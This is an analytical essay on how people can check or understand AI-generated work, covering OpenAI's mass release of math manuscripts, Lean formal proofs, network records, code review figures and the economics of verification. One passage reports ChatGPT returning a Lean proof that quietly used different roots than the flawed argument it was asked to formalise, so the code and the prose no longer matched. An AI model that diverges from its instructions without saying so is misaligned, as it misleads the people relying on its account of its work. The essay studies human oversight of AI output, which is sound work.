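Many of the manuscripts come with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results have one, according to the repository's own figure, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Coverage looks similar for famous problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families chosen for their prominence and labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the headline result. Xie didn't run any of the Lean code, and inspected only part of what two of the 19 claim.

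Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. The three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). Fakti.bg reports that an internal OpenAI audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

More errors of this kind could spread because some of the manuscripts depend on others. One claims that no algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have rational solutions. Xie notes that its proof relies on a result from another OpenAI manuscript, and neither has a formal proof.

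*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI refereeing system, found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the results in the October release will probably turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

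People are taking much longer to understand the proofs than computers take to check them. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Seven weeks later mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

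Some of the October manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought only seven were relevant and only one had a formal proof.

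If a suitable specialist needed a month to understand one family, the whole release would take 31 years of work, or a month for 372 specialists. Mathematicians could probably absorb one such release if they thought it worth the time, but they could not absorb one every month. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called it the beginning of human understanding of this work, not its completion.

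### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

To check a proof in Lean, somebody writes the theorem as code, then a proof in steps small enough for a computer to test. A program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If the proof compiles without gaps or extra axioms, and the kernel works properly, the theorem as written in the code is true.

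It doesn't matter who wrote a Lean proof, because Lean's kernel rejects any invalid step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how a single model found ten results and then wrote the Lean proofs. The kernel's check is much better evidence that those proofs are valid than the model's rereading and approving its own work, which would have been weak evidence.

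The guarantee covers only the theorem as written in the code. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, but mistakenly defines "even" as divisible by four. The proof compiles, but it shows only that the sum of two multiples of four is a multiple of four. So a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out.

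Even careful people often make mistakes in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal, which researchers translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found errors in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers reviewed these findings themselves and fixed the problems before release. Still, a person can check a statement far more quickly than a 200-page proof.

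A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe a test with a simple theorem, that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The theorem is true, but the proof they gave ChatGPT factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong and is negative at *x* = 0. The user asked for this argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct roots instead, so the code compiled although the written argument was false.

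They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less than the paper claims. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

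Bastounis and colleagues also show that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem. A person or an AI system may still translate a particular paper correctly, but no program can be relied on to do so for every text.

These mismatches matter for the understanding requirement because a mathematician who studies the paper may be learning an argument that nobody has checked, while the checked argument may exist only as code. Xie found that the Lean files for one prominent result, about programs with very little memory, use obfuscated names. Lean's kernel checks the proof the same way regardless, but a person loses clues that would help them follow it.

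A person who checks every line of a proof may still be unable to explain why the theorem is true. For example, one of the manuscripts claims a new result in topology that takes about 1,700 lines of calculation to verify. A reader could confirm each line without seeing an overall reason for the answer.

### Records that a short program can check

The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest possible network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any point can be reached from any other in at most a given number of steps. If the limits are three links and two steps, a point has at most three neighbours, and each neighbour leads to at most two more points, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. A network of this size exists. For most larger cases nobody knows the maximum, so mathematicians keep a table of the largest networks found so far.

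DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, affecting 80 of the table's 126 entries. He warns that the historical log leaves out some advances and that the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

Checking a record takes very little work. A short program counts the links at each point and measures the distance between every pair of points. Nobody has to trust the system that found the network, and there is no long formal statement to get wrong. So under a checking requirement, almost all of these records could be used as soon as somebody found them.

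The understanding requirement is harder to apply. The program's output proves that every pair of points in the network is close enough, so a person can explain why the record is valid. But that doesn't explain how to build a larger network, or why this pattern of links works when millions of others don't. People lose nothing if a list of distances counts as an explanation, but if they have to know the principle behind the design, they might have to set aside most records that came from an unexplained search.

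### More code, but not as much more software

Software companies already have a way for people to check AI's work. When developers want to change a shared program, they submit a pull request, and colleagues usually review it before somebody merges it into the program. If the change causes trouble, they can revert it.

In July 2026, He et al. reported on 802 developers whose pull request output had reached 2.09 times its baseline. The share of pull requests merged stayed flat, so the number of merged changes must have roughly doubled too. The share later reverted also stayed flat. If reviewers had already been working at a fixed maximum, review would have held merged output near its old level, and it evidently did not.

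But these figures don't show how the reviewers kept up. If they spent as long on each pull request as before, total reviewing time more than doubled. If the total stayed the same, they spent only 48% as long on each one. The reviewers may also have used AI, or the pull requests may have become smaller. Flat revert rates are somewhat reassuring about quality, but developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

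Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) looked further along the process. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The step-by-step model of a project gives a rough idea of what could produce this gap. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work:

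1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.3

The other 64% would include human review, but also choosing features, testing, fixing conflicts between changes, and dealing with customers, and the figures don't separate these. Developers may also be using AI to write code they would never have bothered to write before, which would raise activity without bringing a release any closer. Downloads are even weaker evidence about review, since they depend on how much software people want.

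Together, the two studies suggest that the tightest limit comes after review. Merged changes roughly doubled in one study, while releases rose much less in the other. Teams may be accepting the extra code but struggling to turn it into products. This is only a guess, because the studies may cover quite different developers.

Neither set of figures shows whether anyone understood the code. A reviewer can merge a change because it passed its tests, without being able to explain it. DeBardeleben reports that, by OpenAI's own preliminary figures, agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. To follow all of that work, staff would have to understand it in less than a third of the time the agents took, even if they did nothing else.

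### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify what AI does. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and on how long they have to wait to find out whether something worked. This opens a gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify.

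Suppose an agent drafts a contract for $1 and a lawyer charges $60 to check it, so the checked contract costs $61. If the agent became free, the price would fall only to $60. Once checking makes up most of the cost, cheaper AI barely lowers the price of a checked contract, although it makes unchecked contracts more plentiful.

Now suppose a sound contract is worth $100 to the company, but 2% of drafts contain a flaw that makes them worthless and causes $4,000 of damage, of which $500 falls on the company and the rest on other people. The lawyer catches every flaw, and the company throws those drafts away. The average gains per contract are then:

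| | Gain to the company | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 98 − 1 − 10 = $87 | 98 − 1 − 80 = $17 |
| Checked | 98 − 1 − 60 = $37 | 98 − 1 − 60 = $37 |

The company makes more by skipping the check, even though society as a whole would be better off with it. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would hire the lawyer. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason. Like Jeannot, they worry that too few experts will be left to check AI's work.

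OpenAI's October release fits the model fairly well. The company gained attention at once, while much of the work of finding errors fell to mathematicians who hadn't asked for it. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. OpenAI did describe the manuscripts as raw research data, warn that unformalised results might contain errors, and promise to fund workshops to help people interpret them.

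OpenAI handled a later result differently. In late October it said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof avoids spreading a false result but also prevents other mathematicians from helping to check it.

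The software figures are harder to reconcile with the model. A shortage of reviewers should have limited the number of merged changes if companies kept checking carefully, and more changes should have needed reverting if they didn't. He and co-authors found neither. Reviewing may now take less work, or the errors may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

### Can AI do the checking?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. An AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years, supports their warning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that twelve rounds of checks by three leading AI systems found no errors in an early draft that contained one.

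If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all of them would have missed it only about once in 4,000 cases. Even at 20% per round, they would all have missed it only about 7% of the time. So either the error was very hard to see or the checks tended to fail together. Either way, the twelfth approval added much less assurance than it seemed to.

OSVerify then found the error using GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than at least one of the models that had missed it. This suggests that how people organise AI checking can matter more than the strength of the model. It also shows that AI can usefully verify work as long as people know what to trust. A mathematician can judge whether a reported error is real by looking at the line in question, but a report of no errors gives them no particular line to check.

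Formal proof is a clearer exception to the warning. AI takes over most of the work of verification by writing a proof in a form that a simple, trusted program, called a kernel, can check. A sound kernel rejects a false step even if AI systems share a blind spot and all miss the error. By early October 2026, the best AI prover had formalised the proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems in the Annals dataset. These theorems had already appeared in a journal, so new AI-generated proofs may be harder to formalise.

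Blind spots can still affect the formal statement. The AI audits of the Annals dataset caught errors that people had missed, but people then reviewed their findings. In mathematics, AI has made the human share of checking small but has not eliminated it.

Few other fields can do this as well. A theorem can be stated exactly in a page or less, whereas nobody has written down everything a hospital's booking system should and shouldn't do. Automated tests check only the cases somebody thought of. If the same AI system writes the program and the tests, it may overlook the same case in both, as Catalini and colleagues fear. Their warning therefore applies to much software and most advice, but not to mathematical proof.

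### Why understanding cannot be delegated

Catalini and colleagues use "verification" to cover both whether an agent's output deserves trust and why the agent did what it did. The two need to be separated because a company can meet a requirement to check output by using a machine that people have good reason to trust, whereas a requirement to understand the output means that some human must be able to explain it.

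Heidari and Mohseni give the philosophical basis for this. People can acquire knowledge through testimony, but to understand something they have to grasp it themselves. A mathematician can learn from Lean that a theorem is true, as a patient can learn from a doctor that a drug works, but neither can explain why without thinking further.

Heidari and Mohseni reject the idea that an AI system's understanding would be enough if the system counted as a member of the scientific community. Their reason is that people could then control the world without understanding it, the outcome Heidari and Mohseni want to prevent. Anyone who accepts the idea has given up the requirement that humans understand.

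AI can still make understanding quicker. Xie used an AI reading of each family to pick out the new ideas and trace them through the proof, then compared those ideas with earlier work. One was a lemma about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. OpenAI's manuscript used the lemma for circuits three layers deep. Xie reports extending it to any fixed depth, with the proof to follow in a separate paper. If that proof holds up, it will be evidence, though from only one lemma so far, that people can learn something reusable from these manuscripts.

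Some mathematicians don't regard checking as a substitute for understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances the subject, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The association wants a science that puts human understanding at the centre. If theorems are valuable mainly for what they teach people, a society loses little by setting aside one that teaches nobody anything.

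One of OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication supports this view. Computers constantly multiply large grids of numbers, and the manuscript claims that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* grids grows no faster than about *n*^2.25. Xie notes that the proof gives no method for doing the multiplication. The result's practical value therefore depends largely on whether somebody understands it well enough to find one.

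Other theorems are useful as soon as someone has checked them. Computer scientists have proved many results about which problems are hard to solve even approximately by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI's release includes a claimed proof of the conjecture with Lean code. If the code compiles and states the conjecture correctly, those results no longer depend on that assumption, even if nobody can explain the proof.

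### How much loss a checking requirement would avoid

The share of the loss that people would avoid by switching from an understanding requirement to a checking requirement is

*share avoided* = (*B*(checking) − *B*(understanding)) / (*B*(no rule) − *B*(understanding))

where *B* is the benefit under each rule. Suppose 100 mathematical results are equally valuable, 42 have a Lean proof with the right statement, and people can explain 5, all of them among the 42. The 5 is invented, since nobody has counted. A checking requirement would then avoid (42 − 5)/(100 − 5), or 39%, of the loss. If AI formalised 80 of the results, it would avoid 79%. The actual shares would be somewhat higher, because some of the unchecked results are probably wrong and would have been worth nothing.

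The ratings below are the author's judgement. They use the same scale as the earlier comparison of fields, where "high" means losing more than half of AI's benefit.

| Field | What people still do when machines check | Loss under an understanding requirement | Loss under a checking requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorems | Confirm that the formal statement is the right one | High by number of results, but perhaps low by value if theorems matter mainly for what they teach | Moderate now, low if AI can formalise most proofs |
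| Network records | Almost nothing | Low if a list of distances counts as an explanation, otherwise high | Low |
| Software | Decide what the program should do, and look for cases that the tests miss | High | Low where tests are thorough, otherwise moderate |

The rating for software under an understanding requirement is the least certain. Developers may already understand most of the AI-written code they merge, in which case they would lose little under the requirement, or they may understand almost none of it. A company could find out by randomly sampling merged changes and asking the people who approved them to predict what the program would do in cases the tests don't cover.

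Mathematicians could do something similar with OpenAI's release. They could draw 50 of the 372 families at random, give a specialist a month with each, and ask the specialist to explain the proof to a colleague. The colleague would have to say which steps would fail if one of the theorem's assumptions were dropped. If the colleague answered correctly for 25 of the 50, the share that people can understand in a month would be about half, give or take 13 percentage points. Repeating the test with an AI tutor would show how many more of the proofs people could understand with better explanations.
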